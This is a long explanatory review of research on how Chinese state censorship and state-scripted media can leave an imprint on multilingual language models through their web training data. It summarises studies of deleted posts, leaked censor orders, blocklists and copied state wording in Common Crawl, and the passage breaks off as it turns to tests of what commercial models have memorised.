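# Measuring the imprint of state censorship on multilingual language models

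## How state control of text can reach a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. Some governments strongly influence what is on the web in their country's language. Their censors delete posts, and their press offices write articles for newspapers to print. A model trained on this text may repeat its slant and omissions to anyone who asks in that language, including people outside the government's reach. Researchers have studied the problem mostly for Chinese.

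Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of Xinjiang in northwest China. They asked in both Simplified Chinese, the standard script in the mainland, and Traditional Chinese, the standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The Simplified answer was a short ethnographic entry on the region, the Turkic language, farming, music and festivals. Its last sentence acknowledged "some tense relations" with the Han, China's majority, and attributed them to unnamed social, religious and political factors. The Traditional answer had two sentences on religion and culture, then described surveillance, camps, forced study of Chinese, and genocide, and ended with a passage on foreign condemnation.

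Translation cannot explain the difference, because the request uses the same words in the same order in both scripts. The study worded it as 告诉我关于维吾尔人的事 in Simplified and 告訴我關於維吾爾人的事 in Traditional, and only five of the eleven characters differ in form. A computer stores the two forms of a character under different numbers, so a model can tell them apart, and text in the two forms comes largely from different places. A single pair of answers proves little, since a chatbot's reply varies from one run to the next and this pair was chosen as an illustration. The full study ran each prompt ten times on seven models between November 2024 and January 2025. All seven have since been superseded.

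### What a multilingual model learns from

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a single Chinese character. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a vast collection of text through the model and adjust the weights step by step so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. This procedure makes continuations that occur often in the collection likely, without checking who wrote them or why.

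After pretraining, developers post-train the model to behave like an assistant by showing it examples of good answers or rewarding the answers that raters prefer. They also teach it what to refuse. The effects of pretraining are hard to remove at this stage. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the effect of particular training material without damaging the model.

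A multilingual model has one set of weights for all its languages. Its developers pretrain it on ordinary text in each language and on parallel corpora, which are collections of translations. *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025), a survey of the field, names Common Crawl and Wikipedia as the leading sources. Because the weights are shared, a fact from English text can appear in a Chinese answer. But this transfer is only partial. Waight and colleagues note that a model prompted in one language tends to draw more heavily on the training text in that language. The same model can therefore give different accounts of the Uyghurs depending on the language of the prompt.

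Common Crawl is a nonprofit, founded in 2007, that copies web pages and gives the copies away. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, and the October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Its software prioritises addresses that are close, by hyperlinks, to the core of the web, so a ministry's site is about as likely to be copied as an independent newspaper with similar links. Other organisations filter the copies and sort them by language before developers train models on them. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 large models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. Over 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, came from Common Crawl.

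Developers have since become more secretive about their training data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not published the data behind the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested, so the researchers searched the public archive instead. They looked for 326 web domains known to follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media, and found pages from 325 of them. Such text is therefore available to developers, but the search doesn't show how much of it any one model was trained on. Waight and colleagues add a reason to expect a large amount: state-owned news outlets often have no paywall, while publishers such as the *New York Times* have gone to court to keep AI companies from using their articles without payment.

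Most languages also have little training text. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated the share of each language in models' training data by having each model generate 100,000 sequences and counting the languages, assuming that random output mirrors the training text. English made up a much larger share than it does in Common Crawl, where Russian comes second. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes an open model with a trillion parameters, for which 4% of the pretraining text was a multilingual portion covering about 30 languages, drawn mostly from open web collections such as CulturaX, a cleaned derivative of Common Crawl. When a language has so small a share, a government that publishes in it every day can supply much of the training text about its country's politics. Waight and colleagues therefore expect institutional influence to be strongest in languages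 that are scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country.

### What a state can do to text

*Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026), a review of political science research, divides the methods of control into suppression and production. Suppression makes information harder or more dangerous to write, circulate or read. Production increases the supply of information the government prefers.

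Besides removing social media posts, Chinese authorities have selectively deleted criminal cases from the country's open court platform, leaving gaps in the public archive that follow official preferences. China's national filter, the Great Firewall, also blocks every language edition of Wikipedia. A crawler outside China can still copy Wikipedia, so the block does not directly remove anything from the training text, but authors in mainland China cannot easily contribute and write on domestic platforms instead. The largest domestic encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, requires contributors to register under their real names and reviews their edits before publication. Ahmed and colleagues report that it also requires citations from Chinese state media on some sensitive pages, such as those about national leaders.

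An author who has seen others punished may never write the offending text in the first place. Companies censor themselves too. Talgatova describes a study of Russia in which private media firms took down advertisements with anti-government messages although nobody had explicitly ordered them to. According to a recent estimate in the same review, about 70% of censored material in China is non-political. Chinese authorities have acted against "pessimistic" opinions, such as the view that hard work is useless. Gaps in the training text may therefore affect a model's answers about jobs or family life, where few people would think to look for them.

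Governments add text by scripting news for party and commercial papers, running accounts that pose as ordinary users, and flooding the web with material that buries a sensitive subject. This can produce the same balance of opinion as deleting text. Suppose that 1,000 documents discuss a protest, 600 critical of the government and 400 favourable. If censors delete 500 of the critical documents, 100 of the remaining 500 are critical, or 20%. If the government instead deletes nothing and publishes 2,000 favourable articles, 600 of the 3,000 documents are critical, which is also 20%. A model could lean the same way in either case, but deletion may have removed the only documents that named the victims, while a model could still learn those names after the flood. Researchers can also search for phrases from the added text, but they can detect deleted text only by its absence.

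Deletion, alteration and self-censorship leave behind sanitized text. Ahmed and colleagues call the effect of training a model on this text "censorship bias". A broader term is useful for the whole effect of state control, including the influence of articles the state writes itself.

### The imprint as a counterfactual

The imprint of state control is the difference between a model's answers and those it would give had the state not altered the text it was trained on. The definition involves two models. Call the real one M. The other, M′, has the same design, the same amount of computation and the same post-training, and its developers select and filter text by the same rules. They apply those rules, however, to the text that would have existed without the state's intervention. Because a model's replies vary, the comparison has to use averages over many answers. For a question q and some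 score S, such as the share of answers that mention the camps in Xinjiang,

imprint(q) = S(M, q) − S(M′, q).

If 20% of answers from M and 70% of answers from M′ mentioned the camps, the imprint on that question would be minus 50 percentage points. This figure applies only to that question, language and score, so a model can have a large imprint on questions about Xinjiang and none on questions about cooking.

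Nobody can build M′. Waight and colleagues explain that training many large models from scratch on different mixes of text costs too much, and that companies keep the details of their training secret. Even a developer with unlimited money and full access to its own records could not build M′, because most of the text it needs does not exist. Archivists may have saved some posts before censors deleted them, but nobody can recover the articles that journalists were too afraid to write, or the arguments that readers would have had about them.

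Researchers therefore use stand-ins for M′. Ahmed and colleagues use answers in Traditional Chinese, and Waight and colleagues mostly use answers in English. Both comparisons stay within one model, which keeps its design constant, but the two bodies of text differ in more than censorship. Writers in Taiwan and Beijing have different histories and interests as well as different freedom to publish, and the two scripts supply different amounts of training text. ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs in Traditional Chinese therefore doesn't show what the model would have learned from an uncensored mainland web. Another approach is to train a small open model further on state-written articles. This gives the experimenter control over the text, but it measures the effect of adding known text to a finished model, whereas the imprint concerns what the state added and removed before training began. Each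 method yields indirect evidence, and its value depends on how well the researcher can rule out the other differences.

### Three routes to a slanted answer

A chatbot can give an answer that suits a government even if censorship has left no imprint on the model, since training text is only one of the routes by which slant can arrive. It is the hardest route to see, because the model blends millions of documents into its weights and answers in a neutral voice, with no sign of where the answer came from. Waight and colleagues compare this to laundering.

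State control can also reach a model through its developer's rules. A company can train its model to refuse a subject, give it standing instructions about what to say, or filter its replies. China obliges AI companies to keep their products within official limits, and models built there often refuse questions on subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Western developers intervene too. In 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, acknowledged that a change to its software had steered Grok towards a particular political topic. Because M and M′ have the same post-training and the same rules for choosing text, none of this counts towards the imprint, even where a state ordered it. The imprint also excludes a company's removal of critical articles from its own training set to satisfy a regulator, since the articles still exist and other developers can use them. Ahmed and colleagues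 tested only Western-built models to keep China's rules for AI companies out of the result, though a Western company's safety training may still work differently in the two scripts.

The remaining route is web search, which affects a model's answers only after training has finished. Many chatbots search the web before they reply and add passages from the pages they find to the model's input. If censors have removed pages critical of the government, or state outlets fill the top results, the answer can favour the government even when the model's weights do not. A tester can intervene directly by switching the search off, or by supplying different pages, and asking again. A test that leaves the search on and does not record the pages cannot separate their effect from that of the training text.

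### Hard cases

An event may go unwritten about because nobody saw it or because witnesses feared arrest. If nobody saw it, neither M nor M′ has any information about it, and the imprint is zero. If witnesses kept silent out of fear, M lacks information that M′ would have had, so the imprint may be very large. The real collection of text looks the same in both cases, so searching it cannot show which one occurred. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from exiles or leaked instructions to censors.

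A sincere patriot who praises the government poses the opposite difficulty. Talgatova notes that voluntary supporters do much to defend official accounts. If this author would have written the same essay without state intervention, the essay is in the training text of both models and adds nothing to the imprint, however favourable it makes their answers. Waight and colleagues treat such writing as the main thing they must separate from state influence, because Chinese text written without state involvement may still be more favourable to China than English text is. But censorship can give the essay more weight by removing critical text. In the protest example, even if all 400 favourable documents were sincere, deleting 500 critical ones would raise the favourable share from 40% to 80%.

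The workable definition of M′ holds people's beliefs fixed and removes only what the state did to the text. The patriot's opinions may themselves have come from state schools and state television, but removing that influence too would require training M′ on the writings of a different society, which no experiment could approximate.

True statements repeated by state media can also be propaganda, which on Talgatova's account works by framing and saturation and need not contain a falsehood. A thousand state articles saying that the Uyghurs live in Xinjiang would leave no imprint on the question of where they live, because M and M′ would both name Xinjiang. But repetition can change the response to an open request to describe the Uyghurs, because a short answer has room for only a few facts. A model trained on far more text about Uyghur festivals than about the camps may fill its answer with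 festivals, and every statement in that answer could be true.

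## Measuring what censors delete

Once a post has been deleted, it looks as if nobody wrote it. To find out what censors delete, political scientists have saved posts before censors could delete them, submitted posts of their own, and collected the orders and word lists that censors work from. Most of them wanted to learn what the Chinese government fears, but their work also gives anyone testing a language model a list of subjects on which text is missing.

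### Saving posts before the censors read them

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, mainly blogs and local forums, during the first half of 2011. Chinese censors read most posts by hand after publication, so the researchers' software could download posts before the censors read them.

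The researchers had chosen 85 topics in advance and graded them by expected political sensitivity. The artist and dissident Ai Weiwei was in the high group, the one-child policy in the middle group and a popular video game in the low group. For each topic, they gathered all the posts that contained its keywords over six months, about 3.7 million across all topics, and drew 127,283 at random to analyze more closely. The software repeatedly checked whether each post was still at its address. Deliberate removal was easy to distinguish from a broken link because the sites put up notices that the page had been deleted or was under investigation.

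On three subjects that the team monitored almost continuously, censors made the vast majority of their deletions within 24 hours of posting. A crawler like Common Crawl, which visits the web about once a month, would rarely reach such a post before it was deleted.

Censors removed about 13% of posts overall. A topic's expected sensitivity explained little of the variation. Censors deleted 24% of posts on topics graded high, 17% on those graded medium and 16% on those graded low. Timing explained more. Online discussion of a topic tends to stay steady and then jump when something happens. The team found 87 such bursts, roughly the periods when the number of posts rose more than three standard deviations above its usual level. They identified the event behind each burst and sorted the events into five classes: collective action potential, criticism of the censors, pornography, government policy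 and other news. Two people who did this independently agreed on 86 of the 87.

An event has collective action potential, in their definition, if it involves protest or crowds forming outside the internet, if it relates to people who have organised such action before, or if it touches on nationalist feeling that has led to protest in the past. To compare the classes, the researchers calculated a censorship magnitude for each burst:

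censorship magnitude = % of posts deleted inside the burst − % of posts deleted outside all bursts.

Suppose people write 1,500 posts about a town on ordinary days and 500 more during a riot there. If censors delete 60 of the 1,500 (4%) and 300 of the 500 (60%), the censorship magnitude is the difference, 56 percentage points. If the extra 500 posts had been about a rise in electricity prices and censors had deleted 15 of them (3%), the magnitude would be minus 1 percentage point.

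During bursts of posts, the deletion rate rose by an average of 27 percentage points for events with collective action potential, but fell by 1 point for policy and 4 for news. Since censors usually deleted 3 to 5% of posts outside bursts, they must have removed roughly 30% during an average collective action event. Some of the heavily censored events had nothing to do with the government. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province. Censors removed posts about it, apparently because someone other than the state was mobilising people.

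King and colleagues then asked whether criticising or supporting the state affected a post's chance of being deleted. For Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and a bombing in the city of Fuzhou, censors deleted about 80% of posts, whether critical or supportive. For the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices, they deleted about 10% of each kind. They left up a post that called a city government shameless and without humanity, but deleted one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's record on compensating people whose homes it had demolished.

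If this pattern held everywhere, the text left for training a model would contain plenty of complaints about officials and very little about riots. The imprint of censorship on the model would be mostly missing events, which a tester looking only for a favourable tone could overlook.

Censorship magnitude is a poor measure of how much text is missing because it subtracts the everyday deletion rate. King and colleagues found that censors always deleted pornography and criticism of the censors at high rates, so those rates hardly rose during bursts. A tester choosing topics should look at the deletion rate itself and the number of posts.

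King and colleagues acknowledge that their method also misses self-censorship and anything a site blocked before their software could record it. They suspect that these missing discussions are the ones that matter most to the government. They left out microblogs, the short-message services similar to Twitter.

### Submitting posts and running a site

Many Chinese sites hold some submissions for inspection before publishing them, so a researcher who downloads published posts misses any that were never approved. In *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014), the same team avoided this problem by writing and submitting posts themselves. They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites, including the three largest microblogs. Between April and July 2013, they submitted 1,200 unique posts modelled on real Chinese posts about current events.

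Each account sent two posts on different events. One account might support the government in a post about a protest and criticise it in a post about a policy, while another might do the reverse. The researchers randomly chose each account's pairing, the order of its posts and the events they discussed. They could therefore attribute differences in deletion to the content, without assuming that people who write about protests are otherwise like those who write about policies.

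Of the 100 sites, 66 held at least some posts for review. The sites held 40% of all submissions, and 63% of those never appeared, so review stopped about a quarter of everything the team wrote. This overstates the rate for ordinary Chinese posts, because all the submissions concerned political or otherwise newsworthy events, but it shows how much the earlier method could have missed.

To find out how review worked, the team set up a social media site in China that nobody else could use. They bought a web address, rented server space and installed popular forum software, then asked the software company's support staff how to satisfy the authorities. The software did not review posts by default, but a site owner could set it to hold them by keyword, user or time of day. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users, and the researchers used that ratio to estimate that social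 media firms employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors.

Most sites with automatic review seemed to rely on lists of keywords, which made the review crude. The words most associated with a post being held included "masses", "terror", "go on the streets" and "corruption". Posts praising a new anti-corruption policy used "corruption" more often than posts attacking it, so the sites held more of the posts praising it. Government-run sites reviewed the most, perhaps because their staff could lose their jobs over a single mistake.

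Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or opposed the government made no clear difference. Almost none of the collective action effect came through automatic review, so King and colleagues conclude that human readers did the targeting. Their design probably contributed to this result, because they deliberately used the same keywords in the protest posts and the comparison posts, and a keyword filter would tend to treat the two alike.

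Review before publication leaves little text about some subjects in a model's training data simply because of the words used to discuss them, and the lost text includes praise of the government. The experiment cannot measure self-censorship, because the researchers decided what to submit and the results do not show what ordinary users hold back.

### Whether censors delete criticism itself

King and colleagues argued that Chinese censors tolerate criticism because it tells leaders which officials are failing, and act when people might gather. To test whether censors also tolerated criticism of top leaders, they collected 82,280 posts about President Xi Jinping's visit to a Beijing steamed-bun restaurant in December 2013, before censors could act. Censors later deleted 18% of the posts critical of Xi and 14% of the supportive ones, with overlapping margins of error. The researchers also found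 many surviving posts from August 2013 that called for competition between political parties, but these don't show what share of such posts the censors left up.

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, pointed to a bias in the 2011 sample, where many posts coincided with official campaigns that asked the public to comment on proposed policies. Censors had good reason to leave up criticism that the government had just requested, so their leniency is weak evidence of how they treat unsolicited criticism. After reanalysing the data and studying censorship orders, they favoured a more conservative version of the original thesis rather than rejecting it outright.

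Treating all criticism as one category is also a problem. *The Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018) separates complaints about performance, such as polluted air or bad schools, from challenges to the Communist Party's right to rule. Shao observes that real events combine these kinds of criticism with protest. Of the four collective action events in the 2014 experiment, three also challenged the Party: a self-immolation over Tibet, clashes in Xinjiang, and an album in which Ai Weiwei sang about his imprisonment. The fourth, a village protest over farmland, was aimed at low-ranking officials.

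In early 2015, Shao therefore gave Chinese journalists and editors 22 short invented scenarios and asked how sensitive each would be to publish, from 1 (anyone may report it) to 7 (nobody may). Each respondent saw one version of each scenario. In a story about a corrupt official, for instance, some read about the director of a provincial department and others about a minister in the central government. The main analysis used 1,293 answers from 59 people. A strong challenge to the Party raised the score by 1.26 points, and potential for collective action raised it by 1.50. A serious complaint about performance had no significant effect alone, but it added about 0.8 points when it came with a strong political challenge.

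These are journalists' beliefs about censorship, and the respondents were volunteers, mostly from commercial media. Professional news may also face stricter rules than blogs. But journalists who receive propaganda instructions at work know about stories that never reach print, which neither study by King and colleagues could observe.

Where people write may also matter. Ji and Bowersox (2022), in *Censorship in the Semi-private Domain*, ran an experiment on WeChat, the messaging app owned by the Chinese company Tencent, and found that censors treated criticism of the government as harshly as calls for collective action. The writer's identity may matter too. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, studied leaked company documents and government papers to learn which users platforms report to the authorities, and concluded that who is posting often matters more than what they post.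 The state worries about influential people outside the Party. An experiment with newly opened accounts cannot detect the effect of a writer's influence, because those accounts have no followers.

Researchers largely agree that censors target posts about collective action. Even posts about the village protest, which could embarrass only local officials, were much more likely to be deleted. Talgatova finds that later research, in China and elsewhere, shows censors also remove criticism and challenges to a regime's political primacy that don't call for action. The evidence that censors are lenient is strongest for complaints about public services, so a question about a badly run hospital is a weak test of how deletion affects a model. There is better evidence for using questions about a riot or one-party rule.

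### Orders to censors

Leaked orders show what censors were trying to do. China Digital Times, a website that tracks Chinese censorship, publishes orders that journalists have passed on. Shao cites an analysis of 1,403 of these orders, but its author admitted that he could not easily check their accuracy. The journalists are anonymous, and nobody knows how many orders are never leaked.

A former employee of Weibo, China's largest microblog, kept several hundred pages of instructions that managers had issued to a team of about 150 censors between 2011 and 2014. He gave them to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom group. CPJ's *The business of censorship* (2016) explains that software first scanned posts and flagged some for the team, which decided what to do with them. Weibo's owner, Sina, declined to verify the documents, but some match orders that had leaked separately.

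In January 2013 propaganda officials rewrote the new year editorial of *Southern Weekly*, an outspoken newspaper, and its journalists protested. Weibo's managers told censors to delete posts that attacked the provincial propaganda chief or demanded his resignation, adding that "ordinary negative posts do not need to be censored". This fits King and colleagues' account. The documents fit less well with their finding that supportive posts are no less likely to be deleted. In June 2011, after street vendors clashed with security guards in Guangzhou, managers ordered censors to leave up stories of police bravery and calls for peace, and to remove claims that the government had fired first. The clash appears to be the Zengcheng riot, one of the most heavily censored events in the 2011 data. That study did not cover Weibo, whose managers may have drawn finer distinctions than managers at other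 sites.

The documents also reveal measures milder than deletion. Weibo often hid a post from everyone except its author, who might never notice. It could also leave a post visible but stop other users from sharing it. A researcher who checked that post again would count it as untouched, although few people would read or answer it. The replies it would have attracted are also missing from the training text.

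Companies do not always follow government censorship orders. *The limits of commercialized censorship in China* (Miller, 2018) examined leaked Weibo documents and found that the company disobeyed 16% of government directives, mainly because it feared losing users if it censored more strictly than its competitor Tencent. An order therefore shows that the state wanted a subject suppressed, but not how much text was removed.

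After a deadly attack on a police station in Hotan, Xinjiang, in July 2011, Weibo's managers told censors to allow reposts of official news and remove posts that blamed ethnic policy or the police. A tester can use instructions this specific to choose precise questions. Asking a model what caused the attack would be a better test than asking whether it happened, which would reveal little because the official report survived.

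The tools have changed since these documents leaked. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked collection of 133,000 items with prompts for a language model to classify and rank sensitive content. The collection has 38 categories, including ordinary topics such as sport. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), AI tools now make the initial scan and people still make the final decision, particularly on ambiguous cases. A language model can use context that a keyword filter ignores, so the mistakes King and colleagues saw in 2013, such as holding back praise because it contained the word "corruption", may be less common today.

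### Lists of blocked words

Some apps carry their own lists of forbidden words. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) describes YY, a Chinese video network whose chat software checks messages against three regularly updated files. If the software finds a match, it sends the message to the company along with the identities of the sender and the receiver. Researchers who reverse-engineer such an app can read the entire list.

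WeChat runs its filter on its own servers, where outsiders cannot inspect it, so researchers have to send messages and see which ones arrive. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has done much of this work. Its *One App, Two Systems* (2016) analysed how WeChat filters keywords and links. CPJ's *Challenged in China* reports that China Digital Times had collected almost 2,000 search terms that Weibo had banned, some only temporarily, since April 2011.

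These lists are easy to turn into test questions, and later researchers have done so. But a word's presence on a list is weak evidence about the text around it. In *Managing the Message*, Citizen Lab tested WeChat around the Communist Party's October 2017 national congress and found that the app blocked even references to central policies and Party ideology, which may have stopped pro-government messages. The company may have overblocked to avoid trouble. Zhang and Sastry likewise note that publishers of Chinese mobile games largely maintain their own lists, and it is unclear whether any of the words come directly from the government.

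A blocklist also doesn't show how many messages each phrase blocked, which could be a million or none. Blocking private chats removes nothing directly from a model's training text, because those chats would not have reached a public web crawl. A chat blocklist is most useful as a guide to the subjects that companies consider dangerous, which writers may then avoid in public too.

Public WeChat articles are closer to what a crawler collects. Citizen Lab's *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity* (2015) gathered tens of thousands of public posts to identify the kinds that disappeared, but could not yet establish rates of censorship. *Specificity, Conflict, and Focal Point* (Tai and Fu, 2020) compared 2,280 censored articles with similar ones that had survived. Such matching helps to show what censors object to within a subject, and testers can use the recovered articles to find facts a model might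 have learned. Archives of deleted posts are vulnerable. Lingua Sinica reports that FreeWeChat, which stores deleted WeChat posts, has faced legal action from Tencent, and its operator has said it would try to move the site to another host.

### Blocked Wikipedia pages

Blocked Wikipedia pages are easier to study than deleted posts because their text still exists. Until Wikipedia moved to encrypted connections in 2015, China's Great Firewall could detect which page a user had requested and block that page alone. Researchers could request the same pages from inside and outside China and list those that failed only inside. Encryption hides the page's address, so censors must now block a whole language edition or none of it, and the list of individually blocked pages ends in 2015.

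Each page on the list gives a full account of its subject, which a tester can compare with a model's answer. A similar list exists for scholarship. In August 2017, at the request of Chinese regulators, Cambridge University Press blocked access in China to more than 300 articles and reviews from *The China Quarterly*. Both lists identify what the state did not want people in China to read, but not what those people would have written themselves. Developers elsewhere can still train on the blocked text.

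Blocking a website can reduce the amount of text written, even by people beyond the censors' reach. In October 2005 China blocked Chinese Wikipedia, cutting off most contributors on the mainland while those in Taiwan, Hong Kong and elsewhere could still edit. The economists Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu used the block as a natural experiment in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (2011). They found that contributors who kept their access cut their contributions by 42.8% on average. Zhang and Zhu attribute the drop to the loss of an audience. They argue that people contribute partly because they enjoy helping and interacting with others, and they found that the contributors who seemed to value this most cut back the most.

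The block on Wikipedia complicates the use of Traditional Chinese as a stand-in for uncensored text. Writers in Taiwan and Hong Kong were free to publish, but they too appear to have contributed less because of the block. If the missing work affects a model's answers in both scripts, comparing them will not reveal the effect.

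## Tracing state-written text into training data

Government-written text on the web often appears under someone else's name, so researchers have to identify it before they can search for it. Those working on China have used leaked records and looked for near-identical articles that appear in many newspapers on the same day. Some have since searched for the same wording in training data and in the output of commercial models.

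### Officials posing as ordinary users

Chinese internet users have long suspected that the government pays people to praise it online. They call these writers the "50 cent party", after a rumoured fee of half a yuan per post, about eight US cents. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, an urban district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. Writers had sent the office copies of their posts to show that they had done their assignments. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 posts from these emails.

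More than 200 government agencies produced 99.3% of the posts, and the researchers found no sign that anyone earned a fee for them, so the rumour about payment seems to be wrong. In a random sample of 200 posts, the researchers found none that taunted foreign countries and none that argued with the government's critics, though most journalists and scholars had expected such arguments. They classed about 80% of all the posts as cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Many posts came in bursts, some of them just after unrest. After riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office reported to the city government that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the aim was to distract people, though they could not measure how well it worked.

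To find similar writers elsewhere, the researchers looked for Weibo accounts that had commented on or forwarded a county government's posts and had ten followers or fewer. They then privately messaged a sample of these users to ask whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for such work. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of writers known from the leak and 19% of other Weibo users.

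The researchers estimate that 448 million posts were fabricated across China in 2013. The leaked emails contained 30,215 posts from one year. These posts covered 202 of the 1,031 suspect accounts in Zhanggong, so the researchers multiplied by 1,031/202 to get about 154,000 posts, or 0.53 per internet user. They applied this rate to Jiangxi province and then extended the result to China. But they calculated Jiangxi's total using about 20 million internet users, then divided that total by only 14.7 million to get a rate per user. Using 20 million both times lowers the national estimate to about 328 million. Both figures also depend on the assumption that other places are like Zhanggong.

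Nobody has shown how many of these posts reached a language model. The researchers identified new writers by their followers and their contact with government accounts, but a training collection usually keeps only the text of a page and perhaps its address, so a fabricated post in it looks like any other patriotic comment. Newspaper articles are easier to trace because many papers print the same text.

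### Scripted news and a study app

Scripted news consists of newspaper articles that reproduce government-written text. In *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*, Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that on 90% of days between 2012 and 2022, the vast majority of Communist Party newspapers carried at least some scripted news. Commercial newspapers also printed it.

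SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a Stanford University research centre's summary of the study, explains that the researchers looked for similar articles published on the same day by at least 10 of 46 newspapers. Shared text alone does not prove government involvement, because newspapers everywhere print the same agency reports. But reports that papers choose freely, such as football results and weather forecasts, rarely appeared in so many papers at once. The researchers also checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives. Still, the method can only predict, not prove, that an official ordered a particular article, and it could miss scripts that only a few papers printed.

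The share of scripted articles in Party papers rose from 6.1% in 2012 to 7.8% in 2022. On the front page, it tripled to about 20% by 2021. The share also varied by subject, from 41% of articles on diplomacy to 4% on everyday livelihood issues. On sensitive days, such as those of a Party congress, more than half of all articles in Party papers could be scripted. In the first weeks of the Covid-19 outbreak, 708 newspapers together printed fewer than 50 articles a day about the disease, and nearly all were scripted. A model that learned about those weeks from Chinese newspapers would have had little besides the government's account.

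The resulting dataset has 530,694 scripted articles. For their study of language models, Waight and colleagues combined it with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political doctrine. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Party's Publicity Department, which oversees propaganda. The app's users know that its approved material comes from official sources, whereas newspaper readers may not know that the government wrote an article. Together, the two sets of articles are the study's sample of state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government has scripted or selected.

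### Measuring shared wording

The first of the six studies in that paper searched for this material in CulturaX, a cleaned derivative of Common Crawl with 6.3 trillion tokens. Its Chinese portion has about 189 million documents, each taken from a web page. Official articles rarely appear in such a collection as clean copies. A page may contain only part of an article, surrounded by advertisements and links to other stories, so the researchers needed a way to measure partial copying.

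They compared sequences of five consecutive words. A seven-word sentence contains three of them, starting at the first, second and third words. Two people writing independently about a Party congress will use many of the same words, but they will seldom put five in a row in the same order. Cosine similarity turns the overlap into a score from 0 to 1. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the number of times that sequence *i* occurs in documents A and B,

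similarity(A, B) = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ *aᵢ*² × √Σ *bᵢ*²).

When no sequence occurs twice in the same document, this becomes

similarity(A, B) = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B).

Suppose a government script has 100 distinct sequences and a web page has 400. The denominator is √(100 × 400) = 200. If they share 60 sequences, the score is 60/200 = 0.30. If they share 30, it is 0.15. Waight and colleagues counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match, so the page matches only in the first case.

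They chose a threshold of 0.2 after asking two research assistants to judge whether pairs of documents showed copying, exact or inexact, from each other or from a common source. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86% showed copying, and the other judged that 95% did. Some matches just above the threshold are therefore false. The measure also misses real copies on long pages. If a page of 3,600 sequences contains the entire 100-sequence script, the score is 100/600, or 0.17, and the page does not count as a match.

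### What the search found

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The rate was higher among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. Text about the Party leadership would therefore expose a model trained on this collection to the state's wording far more often than the overall rate suggests.

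Waight and colleagues compare the total with Chinese Wikipedia, a source that developers value. Only 0.04% of the Chinese documents had a Wikipedia address, about one for every 41 matches with state-coordinated media. This exaggerates the difference because it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, using a similar number of articles, 0.13% of documents matched. By this fairer comparison, state-coordinated text was still about 12 times as common.

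Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, compared with 8% of all Chinese documents. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers' list of 3,383 mainland news websites may be incomplete. Even so, the ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's site, a machinery manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. A developer who removed every known government and news site would still keep 88% of the matching documents.

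This also limits searches by web address. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt found 325 of their 326 government, state media and other controlled sites in Common Crawl, but their method could not detect state-written text that other sites had copied. It also counted nonpolitical pages, such as those listing a government office's opening hours.

A match shows that two documents share wording, but not who wrote them. Most matching pages were not complete reprints of a state article. Officials and journalists in China use many set phrases when they write about politics, and Waight and colleagues think the spread of this standard language explains more of the matches than direct reprinting does. Some of this language may come from people who sincerely support the government, and a critic who quotes a long official statement would also match. The 1.64% therefore measures how far the state's wording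 has spread, not the share of documents that the government planted.

This figure probably understates how much text the state has influenced, since the two sources cover only part of what the government produces. As a check, the researchers repeated the search with 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and almost 90,000 transcripts from the state broadcaster's evening news. Match rates rose for every type of page, including pages about football and the weather. But Xinhua reports a lot of ordinary news, so a match with one of its articles is weaker evidence of political control.

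### Testing what commercial models remember

The training data of most commercial models is secret, so researchers cannot search it this way. The second study instead looked for traces of state-written text in the models themselves. Language models sometimes memorize passages, especially ones repeated often in training, and reproduce them when given the opening words.

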